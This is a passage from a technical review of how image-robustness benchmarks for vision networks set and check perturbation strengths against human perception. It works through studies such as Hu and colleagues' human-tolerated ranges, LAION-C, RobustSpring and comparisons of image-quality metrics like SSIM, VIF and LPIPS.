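Daudén-Oliver and colleagues divide each curve by its estimated random variation, which they say makes the curves comparable. This gives the curves a common unit, roughly how reliably people can tell the levels apart, which is useful for comparing one perturbation across photographs. For instance, their scale values for rotation are higher on a picture with a marked horizon, as one would expect. But the unit doesn't measure how strong a perturbation looks. People might easily distinguish ten small rotations and still find the largest one less severe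 than moderate static. Another weakness is that the estimated variation mixes each person's inconsistency with disagreement between people, because the 105 observers gave about 20,000 answers for 96 curves of 210 comparisons each, or roughly one answer per comparison.

Pastor, Krasula and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale*, state that separate MLDS scales for different source pictures are generally not comparable. They link the scales by adding trials in which observers see two versions of one picture and two versions of another and say which pair differs more. Fitting all the answers together then puts every scale in the same unit. The same design would work for blur and noise on one photograph. Pastor and colleagues tested their design only on simulated observers, with 25 pictures at seven levels each. A version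 that repeatedly dropped the comparisons with the most obvious answers needed about 40% fewer trials than the full design to reach the same accuracy.

Linking trials need a question that makes sense for both perturbations. Vincent, Maertens and Aguilar (2024), in *What Fechner could not do*, used a related method, conjoint measurement, to put grey patches from two different surroundings on one scale of lightness. Observers compared patches within and across the surroundings, and the simulated version took 2,850 trials. One assumption they list is that both sets of stimuli vary along a single internal dimension. That is plausible for the lightness of grey patches but doubtful for blur against static, because people differ in how they weigh lost detail against added clutter. The software will still return a common scale, but it will be a compromise that may not match any one person's judgments.

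If the benchmark only needs its levels to match across perturbations, another method takes less work. The experimenter first spaces the noise levels evenly, then shows each one next to a blurred copy of the same photograph and lets the observer adjust the blur until both look equally degraded. Vincent and colleagues show that such matches cannot reveal how perceived strength grows within either perturbation, because infinitely many pairs of curves would produce the same matches. That limitation doesn't matter here, since the spacing comes from the noise scale.

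Recognition thresholds can be used to match perturbations by difficulty instead of visible strength, without comparing one type directly with another. Levels of blur and static that both reduce accuracy to 75% are equally difficult by this measure, provided the observers had the same 16 words, the same viewing time and comparable photographs.

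## Limiting tests to what people can still recognise

Some researchers use the recognition threshold, the strength at which people start to fail, to set the upper limit of a robustness test. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the system's answers either. The proposal is meant for products such as self-driving cars, where software takes over a job that people do by eye. Earlier methods for verifying a network's robustness mostly covered changes that are almost invisible. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C used visible changes, but their designers had not checked the strengths against people. Hu and colleagues wanted to include visible changes and base the upper limit on human performance.

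### From a list of hazards to a tolerated range

Hu and colleagues first choose perturbations that could matter for safety. They start from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can fail, sorted by whether the problem lies in the light, the air, the object, the camera or the algorithm. A change to a single image cannot represent a faulty algorithm, a conflict between several cameras or an event that unfolds over time, so they drop those entries and keep 954. ImageNet-C and Albumentations, a library of image-editing functions, together offered 50 perturbations. Of these, 45 matched an entry on the list, and 31 of those could also vary continuously in strength. Taking one perturbation per entry left eight. Each has a plausible cause on the list, such as an out-of-focus lens, but the list doesn't show that the computed version looks like the real effect.

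The next step is to measure strength in a way that works for every perturbation and every photograph. The severity parameter won't do, because its effect depends on the photograph. Hu and colleagues instead define the *visual change* as

Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF is a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Δv runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for total loss. They also set it to 0 if VIF rates the altered picture as better than the original, or if a second formula rates the change as invisible. Shen and colleagues, who use nearly the same measure, give a photograph with a trace of frost as an example. Its Δv is 0.005, and two heavier coats of frost bring it to 0.71 and 0.96.

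In their human experiment, Hu and colleagues showed pictures to about 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each picture showed a car. For each of eight perturbations, they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, perturbed each at a random strength, and collected five answers on every perturbed picture and five on every original, for a total of 80,000 answers. They also ran an experiment with four of the perturbations on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have much lower resolution.

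They then sort the answers by Δv, divide the scale into equal intervals and smooth the results. The limit for correct answers is the point where accuracy falls significantly below accuracy on the originals. A second limit is the point where people's answers match the answers on the originals less often than they do for the least-changed 5% of pictures.

| Perturbation | Correct answers, ImageNet | Unchanged answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, CIFAR-10 | Unchanged answers, CIFAR-10 |
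|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

People could apparently still spot a car after defocus blur had removed almost all the visual information, but the task was easy, since guessing alone gives 50% correct. For changes in contrast, the limit for accuracy is far from the limit for unchanged answers because accuracy can stay level while answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong. The limits for unchanged answers also have the weakness that they count ordinary disagreement between people as change, because no participant saw two versions of the same photograph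 and the answers being compared came from different people.

These limits mark the point where a drop in accuracy becomes detectable, so they depend on the amount of data, unlike the thresholds in the previous section, which mark a stated rate such as 75% correct. Suppose people get 95% of the originals right. With 100 answers in an interval, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a drop only when accuracy is down to 90%. With 1,000 answers, it detects one at about 94%. A small study therefore tends to report a wider tolerated range and set a harder test for the machine.

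Hu and colleagues checked whether the limits depend on the choice of photographs by refitting the curves to two random subsets, each with 60% of the images. The new curves did not differ significantly from the curve for the full set, but this was likely because the full set contains both subsets. The CIFAR-10 columns show that the limits do not apply to another collection of pictures. Hu and colleagues say that testers need new human data for each task, kind of image and class of perturbation.

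### Two requirements that a program can check

*Correctness preservation* requires a system to be at least as accurate on perturbed pictures within the tolerated range as it is on the originals. For frost, this range ends at a Δv of 0.84. *Prediction preservation* has its own range, which ends at 0.91 for frost. Within that range, the system must keep its original answer at least as often as it does for the least-changed pictures. Testers can apply this second requirement to unlabelled footage.

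Hu and colleagues illustrate both requirements with three photographs and six versions of them with altered brightness. The network ResNet-50 classifies a third of the originals and a third of the altered versions correctly, so it meets the correctness requirement. It keeps its original answer on all three of the least-changed versions but on only five of the six overall, so it fails the other requirement. A network that gets two out of three pictures wrong can meet the correctness requirement because its accuracy on the altered versions is compared only with its own accuracy on the originals. The human data determine which pictures go into the test, but the network doesn't have to match human accuracy on them.

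To pass the full test, a network must meet each requirement with 95% confidence. The program estimates the drop in accuracy from repeated samples of photographs and adds a safety margin of 1.645 standard deviations, and the total must be zero or less. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. Adding the margin of 1.0 gives 1.45, so the network failed. With that margin, it could have passed only by being a full point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which would have required an accuracy above 100%. The test for human observers was much easier because only statistically significant drops counted. ResNet-50's drop is not significant, so the same result from people would have counted as no drop.

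None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. They find this unsurprising because the networks had not been trained on images covering the tolerated range. The strictness of the test is at least as good an explanation for the networks trained on ImageNet, which lost about half a percentage point of accuracy or less. Some losses on CIFAR-10 were too large for strictness to explain, such as one network's fall from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes.

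Checking whether networks kept the same answers also revealed a weakness that did not show up in accuracy. Under JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, one network ranked second of seven on both the existing benchmark and the correctness requirement, but last on prediction preservation. It kept about 94% of its answers across the tolerated range of compression, compared with 99.9% on the least-compressed pictures.

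### Finding and outlining objects

The car experiment covers only naming, but a driving system also has to find objects. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the method by splitting such jobs into steps. In object detection, the system first draws a box around an object (localisation) and then names what is in the box (classification). If precision is the share of a system's outputs that are right, then

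detection precision = localisation precision × classification precision within correct boxes

A system that gets 90% of its boxes right and names the contents of 80% of those correctly has a detection precision of 72%. Instance segmentation also requires the object's outline, which adds a third factor. Each step has its own human experiment, and participants who trace outlines already have the box and the name. Data on the first two steps can therefore be used for both detection and instance segmentation, which Hu and colleagues say can cut the time for experiments by 33%.

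They prove that a system that meets the requirement for every step also meets it for the whole job, but a system can meet it for the whole job while failing at a step. If perturbation lowers localisation precision from 90% to 85% while classification precision rises from 80% to 86%, detection precision goes up slightly, to 73%, and hides the loss. Separate scores can also distinguish systems that look equal overall. Two detectors had the same average precision, 0.39, at finding people in PASCAL-VOC, a standard set of photographs. They were also scored from 0 to 1 on how well they met the requirements. The first scored 0.77 for localisation and 0.84 for classification, and the second 0.81 and 0.73. A buyer who only needs to know that somebody is there would prefer the second.

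There is less human evidence for these extra steps than for naming. The project's page *Human Experiment* describes tests with only two perturbations, artificial frost and brightness changes. Giving people a finished box also changes the task. If the boxes include objects that participants would have missed, multiplying the two human scores does not give their score for finding and naming objects unaided.

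### Accuracy over the whole range

Hu and colleagues reduce the human data to a cutoff, so their test does not account for how quickly people's accuracy falls or what happens beyond that point. Shen and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, keep the whole accuracy curve. Their crowd experiment, the 16-category naming task with 7,718 participants, covered 14 perturbations. Nine came from ImageNet-C, four from Albumentations, and one, uniform noise, from an earlier comparison of people and networks.

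They apply random strengths to the photographs, calculate Δv for each result and divide the scale into 40 narrow bands. They compute the share of correct answers in each band, then fit these shares with a smooth curve that can only fall as Δv rises. The area under this curve is the average accuracy over the whole range, with every degree of visual change counting equally regardless of how many test pictures have it. People's accuracy falls slowly at first and much faster after a turning point, which for uniform noise is at a Δv of about 0.8.

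Measured this way, ImageNet-C has large gaps. Shen and colleagues count a band as covered if it contains at least 20 pictures. ImageNet-C covers 59% of the scale for brightness, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur and glass blur. Their own pictures cover between 59% and 100%, depending on the perturbation. With Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no pictures below a Δv of 0.5, so its score mostly reflects strong noise. This affects comparisons between networks. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but the newer one does better over the whole range, and the ranking of another pair of networks reverses.

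ImageNet-C's pictures with defocus blur all fall between 0.2 and 0.8. Hu and colleagues found that people could tell whether a picture showed a car up to 0.98, so for this perturbation and this easy task, the "pulverizing" end of ImageNet-C is still well within human ability.

Even when tests cover the full scale of Δv, testers must still choose how much weight to give each part of it. Weighting every value equally is one choice, but Shen and colleagues suggest that testers might give heavy snow more weight for a system that will work in the Arctic.

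To compare networks with people, they use two indices. The *Human-Relative Model Robustness Index* (HMRI) measures how close a network comes to people, and the *Model Robustness Superiority Index* (MRSI) measures how far it surpasses them:

HMRI = 1 − (average human lead ÷ average human accuracy)

MRSI = average network lead ÷ average network accuracy

People's lead over a network counts only at perturbation strengths where it is positive, so the network cannot offset a weakness at one strength by doing better at another. This invented example uses five equal bands in place of the whole curve.

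| Δv | Human accuracy | Network accuracy | Human lead | Network lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The HMRI is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.73, or 0.89, and the MRSI is 0.03 ÷ 0.68, or 0.04. Dividing the two averages would give 0.93 and hide that the network is 20 points behind people on badly degraded pictures that people can still recognise.

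None of the 21 networks that Shen and colleagues tested reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise. However, the three best beat people at a Δv above 0.85, where human accuracy was already falling fast. The gap between people and networks was widest for blur. The networks closest to people were vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

Shen and colleagues also report that the three best networks kept their answers unchanged at least as often as people did over the whole range, but this comparison favours the networks. A network gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, so its curve starts at 100%. The human curve starts lower because, as in the car experiment, the answers for the original and perturbed pictures came from different people.

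Hu and colleagues left open whether training on the full tolerated range would help networks meet their requirements. A small experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests that it would help but not be enough. They retrained a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 pictures with the new spread of perturbation strengths. Its HMRI for accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur and from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost. The training and test pictures had the same kinds of perturbation, so the experiment does not show that the network would cope better with a new kind.

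### Noises that affect people alike

When Shen and colleagues plotted human accuracy against Δv, the curves for the four types of noise (Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse) looked much the same. The curves for five types of blur also resembled one another. The researchers call the perturbations within each group "visually similar" and suggest that testers could reuse human data within a group to save money.

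The networks' accuracy under Gaussian and uniform noise did not differ significantly up to a Δv of 0.8, but beyond that it was higher under uniform noise. Gaussian noise occasionally changes a pixel by a very large amount, while uniform noise never exceeds a fixed limit. People seem not to benefit from that difference in a very noisy image, but the networks do. A tester who uses human data from one type of noise for another therefore still has to test the network on both.

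The claim that the noises affect people alike rests on overlapping confidence intervals. Shen and colleagues draw an 83% interval around each curve and treat two curves as similar if the intervals overlap. They chose 83% because, for two estimates of about equal precision, a gap between such intervals corresponds roughly to a significant difference at the 5% level. An overlap, however, shows only that the study did not detect a difference. Suppose people name 80% of objects correctly under one noise and 76% under another, with 200 answers for each. The intervals run from 76% to 84% and from 72% to 80%, so they just overlap. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 points lower accuracy under the first noise to 12 points higher. With fewer answers, the intervals are wider and more perturbations count as "similar".

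An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher decides beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say 3 points, and must then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. The large crowd sample may well be enough to show equivalence for some pairs of noises, but overlap alone does not establish equivalence.

Shen and colleagues also propose a quick check for new perturbations. Participants see two pictures and say whether the same kind of perturbation altered both. If they do no better than chance, the two kinds count as similar. This takes about 5 minutes instead of 5.5 hours, but a short test can miss a real difference. They acknowledge that the check can also err the other way, because two perturbations can look quite different and still make objects equally hard to recognise.

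### From a human lead to LAION-C

The 16-category task goes back to *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018. At that time, people did far better than networks on distorted pictures. By 2021, the same line of work had led to *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision*. Shen and colleagues argue that this later paper underestimated the remaining gap because it used only preselected distortion strengths.

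*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) questions whether older perturbations still test how networks handle unexpected images. Many newer networks learn from huge collections of web images, such as LAION, that already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect practice with such damage instead of an ability to handle the unexpected. Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that a network is unlikely to have met. For instance, the mosaic distortion rebuilds a photograph from small tiles of other photographs, and the stickers distortion covers it with patches. Each distortion has five levels, set so that accuracy falls from almost perfect to chance, either for people or for one particular network.

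The human data come from a laboratory experiment rather than crowdsourcing. Nineteen students with normal or corrected vision sat in a dark cabin with their heads on a chin rest, 65 centimetres from the screen. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories, and earned a bonus for high scores. They practised on other distortions so that they could not get used to the test distortions beforehand. Each student judged 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 answers.

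| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched (shifted strips and colours) | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Over all six distortions, the best network, a large vision transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%. The average human observer scored 47.0%, and the best human scores on each distortion averaged 55.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose systems from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% combines the best results of different students, which makes EVA's lead over it more impressive.

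The size of that lead depends heavily on the choice of distortions. Most of it comes from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. On a benchmark with only the mosaic and glitched pictures, the best human scores would average 68.4%, higher than any listed network's average. LAION-C also has no blur, the distortion on which Shen and colleagues found people furthest ahead. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither supports a general claim that people or machines are more robust.

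Li and colleagues also compared mistakes, using a measure of agreement called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a person and a network are each right 80% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures by chance. If they do so on 76%, κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.32, or 0.25. The values for people and networks on LAION-C were between about 0.15 and 0.45, so even networks with human-level scores often failed on different pictures from people.

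### Should human ability set the limit?

LAION-C strengthens the objection to the human limit that a system may have to work where people fail. A test that uses only pictures people can recognise does not show what a system does with the rest. Hu and colleagues present the rule as a minimum for systems that take over human tasks, so it does not rule out further tests. However, their program generates pictures only within the tolerated range, so a tester has to plan those tests separately.

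The usual reason for stopping at the human limit is that a picture beyond it may no longer support its label, but human failure does not prove this. Li and colleagues trained a network on more than 336,000 pictures with the LAION-C distortions, which raised its accuracy at the strongest level of the vertical lines from 19.4% to 90.0%. People did poorly with these pictures, although they beat every network that had not trained on the distortions. The trained network's accuracy shows that the pictures still contained enough information for a network to learn to classify most of them.

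Correct answers beyond the human limit also need careful interpretation. The strongest stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some networks got the answer from the visible background. Such a network may recognise a boat from the water around it but miss a boat on a trailer. It makes sense to report results inside and outside the tolerated range separately. A failure inside the range is hard to excuse, but a failure outside it may be a defect or may reflect too little information left in the picture, and the tester needs other evidence to decide which.

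Brief exposure is another weak point. Both groups of crowd researchers defend it as fair to the networks, and Hu and colleagues also showed the originals for the same 200 milliseconds, which cancels out any handicap that affects all pictures equally. But extra time seems likely to help more with degraded pictures than with clear ones. If so, the tolerated range is too narrow and the test too easy for the machine. That is acceptable in a minimum requirement, but it is a serious problem for any claim that a network surpasses people. LAION-C provides stronger evidence for that claim, because its observers had 2.5 seconds and the best network still outperformed them.

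The rule's wording, "if a human can see it", also suggests a judgement about each picture, but the limits come from averages. Some pictures within the tolerated range will be ones that nobody could name, while some outside it will be easy. A tester who wants to apply the rule literally needs several human answers for every test picture and should keep only the pictures that most people got right. Collecting that many answers is much more expensive, and testers use a range to avoid it.

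Finally, most deployed systems do something other than name objects. Hu and colleagues reply that their definitions work with any measure of performance, including the overlap between a predicted outline and the true one, and *DecompoVision* applies this to detection and segmentation. Each new task needs its own human limits, but Hu and colleagues argue that the experiments take little time. Collecting 5,000 answers at 0.2 seconds each takes 1,000 seconds per perturbation, compared with about 600,000 seconds to label a training set of 100,000 images. However, the 1,000 seconds include only the time the images are on the screen, not the time people take to answer, and drawing a box or tracing an outline takes far longer than saying "car" or "not car".

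## Using image-quality metrics in place of observers

Human experiments need thousands of answers to cover a few perturbations, and few benchmark designers collect that many. Oei and colleagues' RobustSpring benchmark contains 40,000 perturbed frames. At five seconds a frame, one person would need about 55 hours to rate them all once, and would have to start again whenever the designers changed a setting. An *image-quality metric*, a formula or trained model that scores how far a degraded picture departs from its original, takes little computation and gives the same score every time. Designers therefore often tune perturbation strengths with a metric and ask people about a small sample of the perturbed images.

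Results from the sample that people checked extend to unchecked pictures and perturbations only if the metric tracks perception equally well there. This depends partly on what the metric computes.

### What the metrics compute

The simplest metrics measure *pixel distance*. The mean squared error (MSE) subtracts one picture from the other, squares the differences and averages them. Engineers often convert it to decibels as the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

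PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 ÷ MSE)

for brightness values between 0 and 1, so a lower PSNR means more damage. Raising every pixel by 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 decibels. Adding static with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives exactly the same score, although most people would find the static much more disturbing. Pixel distance ignores how the errors are arranged. When *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) compared several metrics on ImageNet-C, PSNR hardly separated the severity levels of any perturbation except brightness.

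SSIM, short for structural similarity, compares small patches at the same place in both pictures. For an original patch x and a degraded patch y,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) ÷ (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) ÷ (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two patches. The left factor falls when the brightness changes, and the right one falls when the contrast changes or the patterns no longer match. C₁ and C₂ prevent division by almost zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. The score for a picture is the average over its patches, and identical pictures score 1.

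A perturbation's effect on SSIM depends heavily on the patch. The table shows the formula's results for a smooth patch, such as clear sky, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and for a strongly textured patch, such as foliage, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise and contrast settings come from RobustSpring.

| Change | SSIM, smooth patch | SSIM, textured patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.115 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
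| Contrast cut to 16% | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| All detail blurred away | 0.90 | 0.02 |

If a picture is four fifths smooth patches and one fifth texture, the noise scores 0.23 and the contrast cut 0.81, so the noise ranks as far worse. If the proportions are reversed, the noise scores 0.70 and the contrast cut 0.45, so the contrast cut ranks as worse. People also notice noise more easily on smooth surfaces, so the score changes in the right direction, but the formula doesn't ensure that the size of the change matches what people see.

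*Understanding SSIM* (2020) collects cases where the metric seems to contradict perception. In one photograph with lowered contrast, SSIM was high in the bright regions, where the visible change was arguably largest, and much lower in the dark ones. Another example is dithering, which imitates grey with a fine pattern of dots. Inverting the pattern barely changes how the picture looks, but it lowers SSIM because every dot now differs from the original. These judgements of appearance are the researchers' own, and to their knowledge nobody had checked SSIM's maps of local differences with observers. SSIM also exists in many versions, each of which requires programmers to make design choices, a problem that *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) tries to remedy. A target of 0.7 is therefore reproducible only if the paper that uses it names the software and its settings.

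VIF, or visual information fidelity, is the metric behind the Δv scale in the previous section. It estimates how much information about the original reaches a viewer whose visual system adds some noise of its own. In simplified form, the information from one patch is

original: ½ log₂(1 + σ² ÷ n)

degraded: ½ log₂(1 + g²σ² ÷ (v + n))

where σ² is the variance of the original detail, n the viewer's own noise, g the fraction of contrast that survives and v the variance of any added noise. VIF adds up the degraded values over many patches and several levels of detail, then divides by the sum for the original. Suppose σ² is 63 times n, so that the original patch carries 3 bits. Cutting the contrast to a third leaves 1.5 bits and gives a VIF of 0.5. Adding noise with eight times the variance of n also leaves 1.5 bits. VIF scores the two changes as equal, but observers may not see them that way.

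In the car experiment by Hu and colleagues, human accuracy began to fall at a Δv of 0.48 for colour jitter but not until 0.98 for defocus blur. Heavy blur removes nearly all the fine detail that VIF measures, but people can still recognise a car from its coarse shape.

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares pictures through a network that has learned to classify photographs, such as AlexNet. Both pictures pass through the network, and LPIPS compares its internal responses, called features:

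LPIPS = sum over layers of the average over positions of Σ w(a − b)²

Here a and b are the scaled features of the two pictures. The weights w come from human choices about which of two degraded patches looked closer to an original.

LPIPS compares features from a classifier, so it may ignore changes that do not affect an object's category. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports that LPIPS was not sensitive enough to fog and changes in overall contrast. Fog in ImageNet-C was noticeable at a glance even at level 1, but the objects remained recognisable, so a good classifier should disregard it. This was the researchers' impression, not a panel result. If they are right, a designer who adds fog until LPIPS reaches a fixed value will add too much. LPIPS can also make a robustness test circular. If the tested system resembles the network inside the metric,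 matching perturbations by LPIPS partly equalises their effect on the system, which is what the test should measure.

*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* found that scores from DreamSim, a newer learned metric, worsened gradually with severity for 10 of 12 ImageNet-C perturbations. Fog was one of the exceptions: its scores levelled off, which the study attributes to fog looking much the same at every level. ImageNet-C's fog may start out obvious and then change little, in which case a designer who wants five distinct levels has to add weaker ones.

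Metrics can even rank the levels of a perturbation differently. One perturbation in the tables by Becker and colleagues imitates a camera with a wrongly set black level, the reading a sensor should give in complete darkness. LPIPS worsens from 0.124 at level 1 to 0.333 at level 5, but PSNR improves slightly from 17.6 decibels at level 1 to 17.8 at level 2 before falling to 15.9. A designer would space these levels differently depending on the metric, and could not tell from the numbers alone which spacing looks even.

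Evidence that image-quality metrics agree with people comes mainly from databases of human ratings, so it is mostly limited to the distortions in those databases. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* describes LIVE, a widely used database with nearly 30,000 scores for 982 pictures. The distortions in LIVE are blur, white noise, transmission errors and two kinds of compression. Good results on LIVE therefore don't establish that a metric matches human judgments of rain, fog or a faulty depth sensor.

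### RobustSpring: twenty perturbations at one strength each

RobustSpring tests programs that match points between images, either to estimate how each pixel moves from one video frame to the next (optical flow) or to estimate depth from two camera views. The clean frames come from Spring, a set of computer-generated scenes. Oei and colleagues chose a single strength for each of 20 perturbations because one program's raw output for all 20 can already reach 2.1 terabytes.

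Because each perturbation has only one level, the choice of strength matters a lot. Oei and colleagues adjusted the four kinds of noise to an SSIM of about 0.2 (final values 0.20 to 0.22) and the other perturbations to about 0.7 (0.70 to 0.75). They set a lower target for noise because SSIM reacts more strongly to noise than to blur, and they picked both targets by trial so that the damage would look about equally strong. The most important comparison, between noise and everything else, therefore depends on the designers' own visual judgement, which they extended to the other perturbations in each group by matching SSIM. As the smooth and textured patches show, another set of images may need different targets.

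The scoring also relies on this matching. Oei and colleagues start from a ratio,

L = ‖f(I) − f(Iᶜ)‖ ÷ ‖I − Iᶜ‖

where I is the clean picture, Iᶜ the perturbed one and f the program's output. The ratio measures how much the output changes for a given change in the input. They then leave out the denominator, on the grounds that all the perturbed pictures differ from the originals by a similar amount. But the denominator is a pixel distance, and equal SSIM does not imply equal pixel distance. RobustSpring's brightness change adds 0.39 to every pixel, while its Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.115. For SEA-RAFT, an optical-flow program, the estimated motion shifts by an average of 0.21 pixels under the brightness change and 1.49 pixels under the noise, a sevenfold difference. Dividing by the size of the pixel change, and ignoring pixels that hit the maximum brightness, makes the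 difference 24-fold.

This affects the average over all 20 perturbations, but not comparisons between programs on a single perturbation, since they all receive the same pictures. Rain and snow alone make up about three quarters of the average score of FlowNet2, another optical-flow program. FlowNet2 ranks eighth of nine by average but third by median, and it performs well on noise. If the designers had made the rain and snow a little weaker, the ranking by average might have been different. Oei and colleagues also publish the median and a ranking based on pairwise comparisons, which reduces the problem.

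The strengths were checked with the question from the first section about which of three versions looked "reasonably" corrupted. The versions had SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2 and appeared in random order beside the clean frame. The check covered one corruption from each family: contrast, fog, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation. Across 14 sessions of 10 choices each, 87.14% of the 140 answers matched the strength in the benchmark. The lowest agreement in any session was 70%.

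Random clicking would give 33%, so the result is good evidence that participants did not find the chosen strengths absurdly weak or strong. It is weaker evidence for the exact targets, because the options were so far apart that participants might have chosen 0.6 or 0.8 just as often over the same alternatives. The scoring formula and the averages also depend on comparing strength across perturbations, but the three versions always showed the same perturbation, so nobody judged whether fog at 0.7 looks as strong as blur at 0.7, or as noise at 0.2.

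Agreement should also be compared with a stronger baseline than random clicking. For four of the five perturbations, the expected answer was the middle strength, which the instructions already favoured. For noise, it was the strongest version. If the five perturbations appeared equally often, a participant who always picked the middle strength would agree 80% of the time. Agreement on noise could also be much lower than the published average. There were 18 disagreements and, on the same assumption, 28 answers about noise. If all 18 disagreements were about noise, only 10 of the 28 answers would match the chosen strength, close to what guessing would give. Reporting agreement for each perturbation would settle this. With only 140 answers in total, the percentages would also have wide margins of error.

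Participants did not judge the other 15 perturbations, which include the rain and snow that dominate the average scores. They also saw only single frames, although RobustSpring makes its weather move plausibly through the scene and appear correctly in both cameras. Judgments of single frames cannot show whether snow looks stronger in motion, or whether flicker between frames makes noise more disturbing.

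### Severity levels taken from earlier ratings

Designers can avoid both a new panel and a metric by reusing perturbations that people have already rated. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) takes this approach in a benchmark of 13,500 degraded photographs, with 27 kinds of distortion at five levels. The settings for 25 of the 27 come from KADID-10k, an older database. Those settings were intended to look evenly spaced, and 30 people then rated the resulting images online. Their ratings agreed closely with laboratory ratings from another database (rank correlation 0.923).

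Goyal and colleagues re-examined the original ratings of 10,125 pictures. Average quality fell almost linearly, from 4.08 at level 1 to 3.52, 3.06, 2.50 and 2.01 at levels 2 to 5. But these averages cover all 25 distortions, and for three of them the ratings did not fall consistently from level to level. Even a perfectly regular average would not show whether level 3 of one distortion looks as bad as level 3 of another.

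Reusing severity levels from an earlier dataset also assumes that its human ratings hold for new images. DistortBench applies the settings to 100 other photographs with its own code. The different photographs and the different code can each change how strong a level looks, so a spot check on the new photographs would still be worthwhile. The two distortions without human ratings are rotations, at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 45 degrees. Their order is obvious, but nobody measured how much stronger each level looks than the one before it.

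Claims of alignment with human perception sometimes rest on less evidence from observers than their wording suggests. One benchmark paper, on systems that locate an object from a description, describes its low, medium and high severity levels as aligned with human perceptual categories. It cites earlier work in support, including ImageNet-C, whose levels did not come from observers either. Its user study tested whether a language model had picked suitable pictures and perturbations for a given scene. This can help exclude unsuitable perturbations, such as snow in a living room, but it does not show that people perceive the "medium" level as medium.

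### Comparing a metric with fresh ratings

*APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight metrics using newly collected severity ratings. Most of these metrics compare whole sets of pictures, while LPIPS compares each degraded picture with its original. The study applied six kinds of degradation at five levels to each of five image sets (faces, everyday scenes, chest X-rays, skin lesions and satellite images), giving 150 conditions. Participants saw the original next to the degraded version and rated the difference from 1 (almost identical) to 5 (strongly degraded or hard to recognise). Their 900 ratings covered 142 of the conditions, with a median of four ratings each.

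LPIPS followed the average ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.85 for the other metrics. But it was also the least consistent across sets of pictures. For the same degradation at the same level, its values typically differed by a factor of 3.4 between two sets. LPIPS can therefore rank many of these degradations roughly as people do, but a cutoff chosen on street scenes may not represent the same perceived degradation on X-rays.

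The correlations may be too high. Each session began with three practice pictures, and after each one the participant saw a reference score, which was the severity level programmed in the software. This taught participants something about the designers' scale before they gave their ratings. Metrics that rise with the programmed level will correlate with such ratings even if untrained observers would have spaced the levels differently. Practice with the full range of damage is useful, but the experimenter should not show participants the programmed level.

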